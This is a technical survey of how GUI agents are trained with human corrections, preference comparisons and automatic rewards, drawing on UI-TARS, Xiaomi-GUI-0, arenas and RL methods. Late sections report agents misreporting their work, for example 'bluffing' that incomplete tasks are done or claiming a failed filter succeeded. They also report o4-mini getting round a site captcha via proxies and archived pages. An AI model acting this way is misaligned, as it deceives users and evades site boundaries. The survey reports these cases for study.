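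An annotator could let a mistake happen and then correct the next step, which would supply the missing example of recovery. The published description does not include an instruction to do this.

Seeing the model's proposal may also lead annotators to accept actions they wouldn't have chosen themselves. An annotator who would have used a keyboard shortcut might accept a slower route through a menu because it is good enough. This saves effort and keeps the data close to the model's own behaviour, but it could teach the model to keep taking mediocre actions.

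### Correcting the first error in a failed attempt

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes a method for correcting attempts after they have finished. Xiaomi's developers gather failures from user logs, automated tests and trial releases, and remove names, phone numbers, account details and order numbers. To limit the work, an annotator replays a failed attempt and corrects only the first key error, supplying the correct action and a short reason. The record also keeps the original action and the type of error.

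The annotator does not correct anything after the first error. If an agent opens the wrong shop's page at step 4 and then puts the wrong shoes in the basket, its later actions may all be reasonable for the page it is on. Labelling them would take time and reveal little about the cause. The rule also suits long tasks, in which the first fatal error decides the outcome. It works less well when an attempt contains two unrelated errors, because the second gets no label until a later model gets past the first.

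For training, the steps before the error become the history, and the annotator's action becomes the target. This teaches the agent what to do on the screen where it went wrong, but not how to recover from the screen that the error led to.

While the agent being trained (the student) performs tasks, a stronger model (the teacher) scores each action and gives a reason. If the score stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, brings the task back to a workable path and returns control to the student. The trajectory contains the student's errors, the teacher's diagnosis and the recovery. The developers also keep the human annotators' error steps as history, so that recovery can start from those situations.

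Limiting the takeover lets the student continue to face the consequences of its own decisions. If the teacher finished every task, the later screens would result from the teacher's actions, and the data would again be largely off-policy.

Waiting for several low scores prevents the teacher from interrupting over one odd but harmless tap. This suits an agent that is stuck or wandering, but it would be too slow to stop a serious mistake that takes only one step, such as sending a message to the wrong contact. The scores are also a model's estimates, and a teacher that overlooks the same mistakes as the student will not step in.

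### What each correction teaches

In the note-taking task, the methods would turn the same wrong click on "New folder" into different training examples.

| Method | Who supplies the label | Screen in the example | Action to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2, live override | Person | List of notes | Click "New note" |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0, first-error correction | Person | List of notes | Click "New note", with the reason |
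| Xiaomi-GUI-0, takeover | Teacher model | Folder box | Close the box |
| DAgger | Expert | Both screens | Click "New note"; close the box |

In both Xiaomi's and ByteDance's systems, the human labels mostly train the agent to avoid mistakes. In Xiaomi's system, recovery from mistakes comes from a model. In ByteDance's, it probably comes from mistakes that annotators noticed late, from the novices' recordings and from the agent's own practice.

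AgentNet's recordings also contain recoveries, but from human mistakes. The teacher's takeovers start from the student's own mistakes, such as repeatedly tapping an unresponsive button or continuing in the wrong app. They are therefore more likely to match the situations the student will face, although their quality depends on the teacher.

### What the corrections cost

Neither company reports how many hours its annotators worked or how many corrections they made, but a rough calculation shows how the two kinds of human work differ. The calculation assumes that tasks take 18.6 steps, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error makes the attempt fail.

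| Accuracy per step | Live: proposals judged per override | Replay: steps watched per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 8 |
| 98% | 50 | 9 |

An annotator in a live session has to judge every action the agent proposes, so each correction takes more work as the agent improves and overrides become rarer. An annotator reviewing replays sees only failed attempts and can stop at the first error, which comes after eight or nine steps on average. The work per correction therefore hardly changes as the agent improves, though the agent has to make more attempts to produce the same number of failures.

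The comparison favours replay because it leaves out two kinds of work. Something must first determine which attempts failed, and an annotator may have to watch a whole attempt to find the step that caused the failure. Watching whole attempts would raise the replay figure to 18.6 steps, about the same as live annotation of the weaker agent.

Besides overrides, each live session should produce a completed task that a person has checked step by step. The model already assigns high probability to many of the actions in that task, so they add little to the loss. The overrides contain actions the model gave low probability, so they have a disproportionately large effect on training.

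Teacher takeovers need no human labour for each example, but a second model has to examine every step of every attempt. Xiaomi uses people to diagnose failures that real users encountered and the teacher to produce recoveries in bulk. This division seems sensible because finding the root cause of a strange failure is difficult, while closing an unwanted box is usually easy once noticed.

### How much the corrections help

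Neither report includes an ablation that isolates the gain from corrections. ByteDance does report scores for its supervised model in the final training cycle, before the last round of reinforcement learning, which can be loosely compared with those of the previous version.

| Benchmark | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2, supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.2% | 64.6% |
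| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 75.8% | 83.7% |

The gains on the desktop and phone benchmarks are tiny. They are a poor test of interactive annotation, because the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes many other changes, including new training data and repeated cycles in which the model learned from its own filtered attempts. Corrections might have helped while something else held these scores back, or they might have contributed little to the gain on websites. The figures still give some reason to doubt that live annotation alone produced a large improvement.

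Xiaomi's results are just as hard to interpret. The developers fine-tuned the agent on about 1.2 million steps from some 120,000 trajectories, which combined corrections with data from three other sources, and then used reinforcement learning. The agent completed 80.5% of the hardest group of tasks in their real-phone benchmark, which require long plans and often several apps, compared with 31.7% for the best other open model. This result could reflect a large benefit from corrections, since recovery from mistakes should matter a great deal in such tasks, but it could also reflect training on the same commercial apps that the benchmark uses.

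The agent did much worse on the group called "Safety & Reflection", where it completed seven of 16 tasks (43.8%). The best other open model completed six. Despite its name, the group is a poor measure of the value of corrections, because most of its tasks test something else. One requires the agent to realise that no series on a video service has a rating of 10, and another requires it to recognise that nobody can cycle from Beijing to Times Square. An agent that is very good at undoing its own mistakes, such as closing a box it opened by accident, could still fail both.

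The ALFWorld experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of corrections, since training on corrected actions alone nearly doubled the success rate. However, a model made the corrections, and the household simulation used text instead of screenshots. The experiment shows that correcting an agent's own actions can work very well, but not how much human corrections add to a GUI agent that has already learned from thousands of demonstrations.

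A convincing test would have two teams of annotators work the same number of hours, one recording new demonstrations and the other correcting the current agent. Developers would then train otherwise identical models on each team's data. Corrections should help more once the agent is fairly competent, because most of a new demonstration then repeats what the agent can already do. For a weak agent, new demonstrations are probably the better use of time.

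### Corrections compared with feedback on chat answers

A correction has the form of a demonstration but also contains human feedback, so it does not fit neatly into either stage of the chat recipe. It pairs a situation with a target action, and developers can train on it with the usual fine-tuning loss. The feedback is a person's judgment that the model's original action was wrong. If developers keep that rejected action, they can use it and the corrected action as a preference pair.

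A ranking of the kind used for InstructGPT shows which answer is better, but not what a good answer would look like if all of them are poor. A correction provides a good answer, which is useful when an agent keeps choosing among several wrong buttons.

Chat models can also suffer from compounding errors, since each token they write depends on their own earlier tokens. Ross and colleagues cite a case in sequence prediction where a program trained on correct previous outputs makes mistakes whose number grows with the square of the sequence length. But a GUI agent's mistakes are often harder to undo. A bad click may change a file or close a window, and the next attempt starts from there, whereas a bad paragraph normally changes nothing outside the chat and the user can ask for another. On-policy examples of recovery are therefore more important for agents than for conversation.

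To correct an agent, an annotator has to know the right action, so training on corrections pulls the agent towards the annotator's own level of skill. Rankings avoid this limit, and WebGPT could surpass its demonstrators because its labellers only had to recognise a better answer, not write one. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the quickest way to reformat a spreadsheet can't supply it as a correction, but may still see which of two attempts produced the better spreadsheet.

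## Human judgements as comparisons, ratings and reward models

Researchers have collected many human comparisons of web and desktop agents but have used them mainly to rank finished agents. In GUI training, the best-documented human preferences are between single actions, such as a wrong click and the click an annotator would have made instead.

### What people can judge

Someone who watches an agent's attempts can say which of two is better, whether an attempt completed the task, or whether a particular step was right.

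Comparisons come mostly from *arenas*, websites where two anonymous agents attempt the same task and a user votes for one of them. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) hired people through Prolific to write a web task, watch recordings of both agents, mark individual steps and vote. A session took about 35 minutes and cost roughly $4.70 in wages, at $8.01 an hour. They kept only 109 of 213 sessions, partly because of outages and logging problems, which raised the wage cost to about $9 per usable comparison.

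The vote itself takes little of that time. When Anupam and colleagues showed 25 of the pairs to new judges, each choice took 57 seconds on average. The judges agreed 57.6% of the time when they could choose either agent or a tie, and 83% of the time once the researchers removed ties. People apparently tend to agree on which of two attempts is better but disagree about whether the difference is big enough to matter.

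*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger arena on Windows and Ubuntu desktops. The researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes on 12 agents, some from volunteers and some from workers paid £6 an hour. To measure agreement, they had three annotators label each of 100 trajectories and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.78 for whether an agent had done the task correctly, 0.72 for preferences, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety.

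Experts can agree more closely on success. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents. They recorded whether each attempt succeeded, included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or got stuck repeating actions without progress. On a subset with two independent labels, the experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. They knew the tasks well and could look beyond the screenshots when these were unclear.

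Judgements of single steps are more detailed but harder to interpret. In BrowserArena, participants judged each step against the goal that the agent had written for it, so a step that searched the wrong shop would count as correct if the agent had meant to search that shop.

### From a choice to a reward

Suppose two attempts at filling in a spreadsheet get scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from a reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted preference for the first:

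$$P = \sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69.$$

The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the judge chose the first attempt and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the judge chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other more than twice as hard as it pushes them apart in the first.

Scores of −3.8 and −4.6 would give the same prediction. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded, and a judge may clearly prefer one of two failed attempts. This is a serious limitation for computer tasks, which often have a definite point of success. *Computer Agent Arena* addresses this by having users rate each attempt's correctness separately. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes another arena for computer agents, where judges can also declare both attempts unacceptable.

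Comparisons capture things that a success label omits. In *Computer Agent Arena*, correctness influenced votes most, and speed made no consistent difference when both agents succeeded. But users sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to correct itself. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 were correct about equally often (52.0% and 49.9%), yet their ratings imply that users would prefer Claude about 61% of the time.

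The researchers released these votes, but in their own paper they used them to evaluate agents rather than train one. The collection is also small for training a reward model, about a tenth the size of WebGPT's comparison set.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. It begins with the same objective as RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$, the policy that maximises this objective is

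$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

$Z(s)$ is impractical to calculate because it involves every possible action. But it is the same for both actions in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. With $a^+$ as the preferred action and $a^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

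$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right).$$

In the note-taking task, suppose the reference model gives "New note" a probability of 0.30 and "New folder" 0.50, and training changes these to 0.60 and 0.20. The first probability has doubled and the second has fallen to two fifths of its original value, so the difference between the logarithms of these ratios is $\log 2 - \log 0.4 \approx 1.61$. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.5$ gives a lead of 0.8 points, the same as in the spreadsheet example, so the loss is again 0.37.

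If the probabilities in the example had instead become 0.15 and 0.05, the loss would be the same, because the first would have halved and the second would have fallen to a tenth of its starting value. But the agent would be less likely to click the right button than before training, and would choose some other action 80% of the time. Developers can reduce this risk by also fine-tuning the model on the preferred actions.

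### Wrong and corrected actions in UI-TARS

In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train the first version of ByteDance's agent. The agent attempted tasks on hundreds of virtual computers, and annotators looked for the steps where it went wrong. For each wrong step, they wrote a corrected thought and action, which formed a preference pair with the agent's original thought and action.

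They then labelled the following step as well, on the assumption that the mistake had already happened. If the agent meant to bookmark a page but closed it by accident, the right next step is to reopen the page and not to carry on as though it were still there. Applied to the note-taking task, the method would produce these two pairs:

| Screen | Preferred action | Rejected action |
|---|---|---|
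| List of notes | Click "New note" | Click "New folder" |
| Folder box, after the wrong click | Close the box | Type "milk" |

The second pair shows how a human would recover from the agent's mistake. The live overrides in UI-TARS-2 don't reliably supply such examples. In both cases the preference is implicit, because the annotator never sees two finished attempts side by side. The pair records a belief about which action is better.

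Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on corrected actions before applying DPO. Comparing the models before and after DPO therefore gives a rough measure of what the rejected actions add. On OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps and scores averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | 18.8% | 22.7% |

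One percentage point on OSWorld is fewer than four tasks, so the smaller model's gain could easily be chance. The larger model's gain, about 14 tasks, is less likely to be. The researchers report DPO results only for OSWorld, which they describe as the benchmark that benefits most from this stage, so the gain on other tasks may well be smaller.

### Scoring steps and click positions

A *step-level reward model* scores one action in one situation. It is most appealing for long tasks. Hu and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning for GUI agents describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end, which gives the training algorithm little information about which steps contributed to it.

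A model trained with DPO implicitly contains a scorer of actions, because the term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ assigns a relative value to every action. In UI-TARS, that scorer comes from human corrections. The teacher in Xiaomi-GUI-0 also scores each of the student's actions, but those scores come from a model rather than from people. BrowserArena's human step marks could in principle train a scorer too, although Anupam and colleagues used them to find common failures, such as getting stuck on captchas.

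Scoring steps is also difficult because the value of a step may depend on what happens later. In unfamiliar software, for example, opening the wrong menu may be the quickest way to find the right one, so a scorer that penalises every detour would discourage useful exploration.

Clicks also allow a finer distinction than right or wrong, because some misses are closer than others. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, short for location preference optimisation, reward an agent for clicking nearer to a recorded target. Despite the name, nobody states a preference between clicks. The model proposes several actions for the same screen, and a formula scores each of them:

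$$r = \frac{H}{H_{\max}} \times \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1000}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the target. $H$ is the *entropy* of the small patch of screen under the click, a measure of how varied its pixels are, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy of any patch on the screen. If the agent chose the wrong kind of action, such as scrolling when it should have clicked, the reward is zero. To compare the proposals, the training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each proposal's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

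Suppose four clicks land 0, 10, 20 and 30 units from the target, all on patches with the maximum entropy. Their rewards are nearly equal, at 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. After the comparison within the group, they become about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training strongly encourages the nearest click and discourages the farthest just as strongly. The formula does not include the button's edges. If the button extends 25 units from the target in every direction, the third click would have worked, but training still makes it less likely.

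The entropy term is more doubtful. Hu, Xia and colleagues include it because people tend to click where a screen contains a lot of information. But a patch of a single colour has zero entropy, so an accurate click in the middle of an empty text box would earn nothing. In their tests, the method still beat three earlier rule-based rewards on most measures of web interaction when used with the same 8-billion-parameter model.

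These collections of judgements differ in where the labels came from and what the researchers used them for:

| Judgement | Source of the labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, wrong and corrected actions | People | Training |
| LPO, click positions | Rules applied to recorded targets | Training |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0, scores for each action | A model | Deciding when the teacher takes over |
| BrowserArena and Computer Agent Arena, votes | People | Ranking agents |
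| AgentRewardBench, success and side effects | Experts | Testing automatic judges |

### Errors that a success check misses

A check that only asks whether the task succeeded gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and an agent that emailed the wrong person. In OpenAI's test of Operator without safeguards, this difference was important. A user could have reversed eight of the model's 13 errors within a few minutes. The five more serious ones were:

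- one email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk
- one medication reminder with the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food delivery order

A program that inspected the final result would probably detect the wrong recipient, date or dish. But it could easily fail to detect the missing labels if the user had asked for something else, because a typical check tests only for the requested change.

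Even when the check notices an error, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else encourages gambling. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of sending an email correctly and a 40% chance of sending it to the wrong person. Trying earns 0.6 on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing if the attempt ends there. If the wrong email costs $c$ points, the average reward for trying becomes

$$0.6 - 0.4c,$$

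and stopping is better once $c$ exceeds 1.5. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and this seems a natural use for human judgement.

Automatic judges do not yet seem able to take over the experts' labelling. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check the labelled attempts for side effects, only about 7% of its warnings matched the experts' labels.

### Agents that ask or hand back control

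OpenAI's main safeguard against these errors was to have Operator ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Its staff wrote a policy that classified actions by how much harm they could do and how easily a user could reverse them. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation. This figure doesn't count unnecessary requests, so an agent could score 100% by asking before every click.

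OpenAI estimates that Operator's confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. A reduction that large requires users to catch nearly every error it shows them. This is plausible for a wrong recipient in a draft email, but less so for a bulk change to hundreds of messages, which few people would check one by one. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator also pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. It refuses some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions.

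Xiaomi's phone agent learns when to stop from examples in its training data. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes about 5,000 samples of 14 abnormal states, including expired logins, captchas, payment checks and network errors. Expert annotators produced these samples, which teach the agent to stop and return control to the user when a captcha appears, but to close an advertisement and carry on. The report gives no separate result for these samples, so their effect on the finished agent is unknown.

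The first UI-TARS agent could also call the user for help, for example when a website required a login. Qin and colleagues' OSWorld tests gave little credit for this. They counted a call for help as a declaration that the task was impossible, so an agent that called for help on a possible task failed it.

Real users seem to appreciate a few questions from an agent. In *Computer Agent Arena*, agents that asked once or twice won more often than those that asked nothing or asked many times. Users' instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as a file's location, so a question could prevent a lot of wasted work. Asking may not have caused the wins, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, which were good at asking useful questions, were also among the strongest agents overall.

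Votes could also teach an agent to ignore a boundary. Anupam and colleagues gave five models 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably showed their agents a captcha. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of ways around it, including a public proxy and copies of pages in the Internet Archive. The researchers count this as a strength, and a user who wanted a hotel price might agree, but Xiaomi's annotators would have taught the agent to stop at the captcha.

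### Long recordings and hidden consequences

A judge can compare two chat answers by reading them, but comparing two agents may require watching dozens of screens from each. BrowserArena's judges spent 57 seconds on average, which leaves little time for detail. Careful comparison would take far longer for tasks that take an agent 40 minutes.

One remedy, used in Kovuru and Jannu's design, is to send a random share of comparisons to three judges instead of one, which shows how reliable the votes are without needing three judges for every comparison. Another is to divide the task. Xiaomi's developers found that judging a long attempt as a whole was unreliable, so they had a model break each request into an ordered list of smaller tasks and check them one at a time. On 320 trajectories, the model's verdicts matched human spot checks 94% of the time. A similar checklist would presumably help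 human judges too.

Arena, which runs public leaderboards for AI models, bases its 2026 leaderboard for general agents on the reactions of people using one agent for their own work, rather than on side-by-side comparisons. These reactions include whether users press "approve" or "disapprove" and whether, after correcting the agent, they accept its fix. Arena assigns models to sessions at random so that it can estimate how much each one improves the results. The extra work for users is small because they already know what they wanted and have a reason to examine the outcome. However, the largest category of task is writing code, and mistakes in a GUI may be harder to notice.

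Some consequences of an agent's actions never appear on the screen. CoAct-1, an agent in *Computer Agent Arena* that could run code as well as click, sometimes chose the wrong tool and caused errors that the replay did not show, so users could see that the result was poor but not why. Giving judges access to the computer helps, as it did for AgentRewardBench's experts, but makes each judgement slower.

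### Agents that look successful

An agent trained to please human judges may learn to look successful without succeeding. WebGPT faced a similar risk, because its labellers could reward convincing sources over representative ones. In BrowserArena, the highest-rated of the five models was DeepSeek-R1, the only one that could not see screenshots. In 80 further tasks on the BBC's website, it never detected the privacy banner that covered part of the page, yet it marked its tasks complete more often than any other model.

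Anupam and colleagues regard this as misleading the user. R1 may not have done so, because it read the page's elements as text and might have been able to find a headline behind the banner. R1's first place also rests on only 109 votes spread over five models. Arena's records contain a clearer example of the problem, which it calls "bluffing", where an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. Arena describes this as rarer than ordinary incomplete work but more consequential.

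Model judges are easy to mislead in the same way. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and counted the attempt as a success. In another, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the basket, but the judge described the purchase as complete.

These agents had not trained on these judgements, so the examples show that some judges would reward the behaviour, but not that feedback caused it. Evidence is mixed on whether having the judge rely on the screen instead of the agent's own account would prevent this. On 25 BrowserArena pairs, GPT-4o matched the original human votes 68% of the time when it saw both the recordings and the agents' written steps, and 79% when it saw only the written steps. GPT-4o may judge poorly when it has to interpret animations, but the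 human voters had also read the written steps and may have been swayed by them too.

Lù and colleagues measured how often 12 model judges agreed with the experts about whether an attempt had succeeded. None reached 70% *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded. The benchmarks' own checking programs had a higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected the same answer in a full sentence.

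## Automatic rewards in place of human judgements

Scripted checks and model judges make mistakes, but they can score far more attempts than people can. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small agent on 128 OSWorld tasks, with eight attempts per task in each of 15 passes, or 15,360 attempts in total. A person judging one attempt per minute would need 256 hours to score them all, while OSWorld's scripts do it at almost no cost.

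Computer tasks suit automatic scoring because they often leave evidence behind. Hu and colleagues give the examples of a web address, a change in a page's code and a confirmed database entry. In the note-taking task, a script could look for a saved note that says "milk". If the task is to find a fact, a program or a model can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. If neither is possible, a model can judge the whole attempt, much as a human labeller would.

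### One update on a group of attempts

Lu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent tries the note-taking task eight times, and the script gives a reward of 1 to two attempts and 0 to the other six. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ measures how much better it did than the group, calculated as in LPO:

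$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The mean reward $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.3)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.3, so that one small group of attempts can't change the policy too much. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.30, the update gains nothing by raising it above 0.39. If the token was in a failed attempt, the update gains nothing by lowering it below 0.24.

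The comparison can reveal which click was wrong, even though nobody has told the agent. Suppose both successes and three of the failures began with a click on "New note", while the other three failures began with "New folder". The advantages for "New note" add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx 1.73$, and those for "New folder" to −1.73. With only eight attempts the result is noisy, and training also makes a pointless click more likely if it occurred in a successful attempt.

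If all eight attempts fail, they have the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and one with a 2% chance does so 85% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that their starting model had solved at least once in 16 tries. They also stored the agent's successful attempts, and when a whole group failed, they replaced one attempt with an earlier success at the same task. On OSWorld, GRPO alone raised the agent's score from 23.5% to 26.0%, and GRPO with these replays raised it to 29.9%.

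### Rewards per task and per step

A reward for the whole task lets the agent find its own route, but gives it only one number for perhaps twenty decisions. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards single steps instead. The model receives a recorded screen and proposes several responses. A program compares each response with the labelled correct action and gives points for the right type of action, a click inside the target's box and sufficiently similar text. It also rewards the correct output format.

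A click anywhere inside the box earns full credit, which is not the case under the fine-tuning loss or LPO's distance formula. But the program still accepts only the labelled action, so the agent can't learn a better route than the one in the data.

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every step a reward based on the final outcome. In a successful attempt, each correctly formatted step that contributed to the solution gets 1. Every step in a failed attempt gets 0. The method then calculates advantages over all the steps in the group, so long attempts have more influence on the average. If the two successes in the earlier example took 10 steps each and the six failures took 20 each, only 20 of the 140 steps would have a reward of 1, and their advantage would be 2.45 instead of 1.73.

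A trained model can also score steps. In *MagicGUI-RMS*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use one reward model to check whether an action fits the interface and suggest a correction, and a more general model to review its assessment. They produced about 72,000 training examples for the first model without new manual labelling. They created incorrect examples by swapping the instruction for a similar but incompatible one, or by joining pieces of different tasks. But the examples came from 39,000 steps that people had annotated, so the automatic labels still depend on human ones.

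Subgoals fall between single steps and whole tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and grounds its evaluation in 67,000 human annotations. Model judges then check which subgoals an agent has met. Dong uses the scores to find where agents fail, but similar checks could provide rewards during training.

### UI-TARS-2's three kinds of reward

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 on tasks with three sources of reward, which the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes in some detail.

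| Training tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Browser games | A script reads the score, level or remaining lives |
| Questions that require browsing | GPT-4o compares the answer with a reference answer |
| General tasks on 690 websites | UI-TARS-2 judges the attempt itself |

The browsing questions give only indirect clues to their subject. In one, the agent must find the record label that signed a group whose founding members included people from the Scottish towns of Dreghorn and Irvine. The agent may need many searches, but checking its answer is easy.

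General website tasks have no reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 acts as the judge and scores whether an attempt succeeded. It receives the full text of the attempt but only the last five screenshots, because more images would not fit in its input. If the agent chose a wrong setting at step 6 of a 20-step attempt, and the mistake was not visible in those screenshots, the judge would have to rely on the agent's own account of that step.

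ByteDance trained the model to judge attempts, using targeted annotation and a separate round of reinforcement learning. People therefore still supplied judgements, but they labelled examples to train the judge rather than scoring every attempt. This is close to InstructGPT's reward model, except that the judgement is success or failure instead of a preference between two answers.

The algorithm was PPO, which WebGPT had also used. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward an agent can expect from its current situation, and uses that prediction in place of the group average that GRPO uses. In ByteDance's early tests, PPO earned higher rewards than GRPO and was more stable.

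| Benchmark | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| 15 games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

The gain on Online-Mind2Web is about 14 tasks out of 300. The improvements on desktops and phones are more surprising, because most of the non-game training tasks took place in a browser. On general website tasks, the agent also learned to finish in fewer steps and write less reasoning per step.

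The table probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed overall, because the SFT model in UI-TARS-2's final training cycle had already learned from successful attempts by earlier versions. The human contribution is also hard to separate, because the SFT model had learned from demonstrations with spoken reasoning and from live corrections, and ByteDance did not test reinforcement learning without them.

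### What the demonstrations still contributed

Luo and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning can reduce the data needed to train a GUI agent. They used it to train GUI-R1 on 3,000 examples, compared with 13 million for OS-Atlas, an earlier agent that learned by supervised fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter base model on the same 3,000 examples. The reinforcement learning model scored 80.1% on the grounding test ScreenSpot, and the fine-tuned one scored 63.6%. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores were 25.2% and 13.8%.

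This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a small labelled dataset through rewards than through imitation, although the comparison was not quite even. The reinforcement learning model trained on the examples nine times, while the fine-tuned model trained on them only once to avoid overfitting. Luo and colleagues also chose the 3,000 examples from a pool of about 14 million. They had a model answer each example ten times, removed those it always got right or always got wrong, and sampled from the rest. Both the selection and the rewards relied on labelled actions, so GUI-R1 used existing human and automatic labels more efficiently but did not replace them.

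ComputerRL used no human demonstrations, which Lai and colleagues considered too expensive. They had several proprietary models attempt the tasks instead. When every model failed at a task, they retried it with a randomly chosen model at each step, since different models are good at different things. They kept only the successful attempts and trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to imitate them. People still had to collect the tasks and the functions that check them.

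| Training stage | OSWorld success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% |
| Imitation of other models | 31.9% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 41.5% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Imitation produced more than half of the total gain, so good starting examples still mattered, even though no person had recorded them. The proprietary models had presumably learned from human data, which may have influenced the agent indirectly.

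Lai and colleagues went back to fine-tuning because the agent had stopped improving. Its choices had become so predictable that repeated attempts at a task were probably much alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare. They fine-tuned it on successful attempts from different points in the first round of reinforcement learning, when it had used a wider range of approaches. This lowered its score by half a point but made its behaviour more varied, and the second round then added 4.3 points. When they continued reinforcement learning without the extra fine-tuning, the agent earned lower rewards in training.

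ByteDance observed the opposite in its GUI and game training, where UI-TARS-2's choices often became more varied over time. Alternating with SFT may therefore be necessary only in some training set-ups. ComputerRL's agent also isn't a pure GUI agent, because it can call functions inside applications directly. Adding those functions to a GPT-4o agent raised its OSWorld score from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training.

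ARPO relied on human data through its starting model, UI-TARS-1.5, which had already learned to operate a computer. Lu and colleagues trained it on tasks it could already sometimes complete, and reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable at those. The 128 training tasks came from OSWorld, the same benchmark they used for testing, and the gains hardly carried over to other tasks. UI-TARS-2's skills carried over much better, perhaps because it practised on hundreds of websites and started from a much larger model.

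### When the check is wrong

ByteDance tested UI-TARS-2 as a judge on 300 human-labelled attempts. It achieved an F1 score of 83.8, which combines the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded with the share of successful attempts that it accepted. Its main weakness was that it accepted failed attempts fairly often. Training still worked, which ByteDance attributes to the many correct steps in attempts that fail only at the end. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces the correct steps as well as the mistakes.

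That explanation is plausible for an agent that already does well, but the same judge could be much less reliable on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts 88% of real successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, 93% of the rewards go to real successes. If the agent succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, that share falls to 32%.

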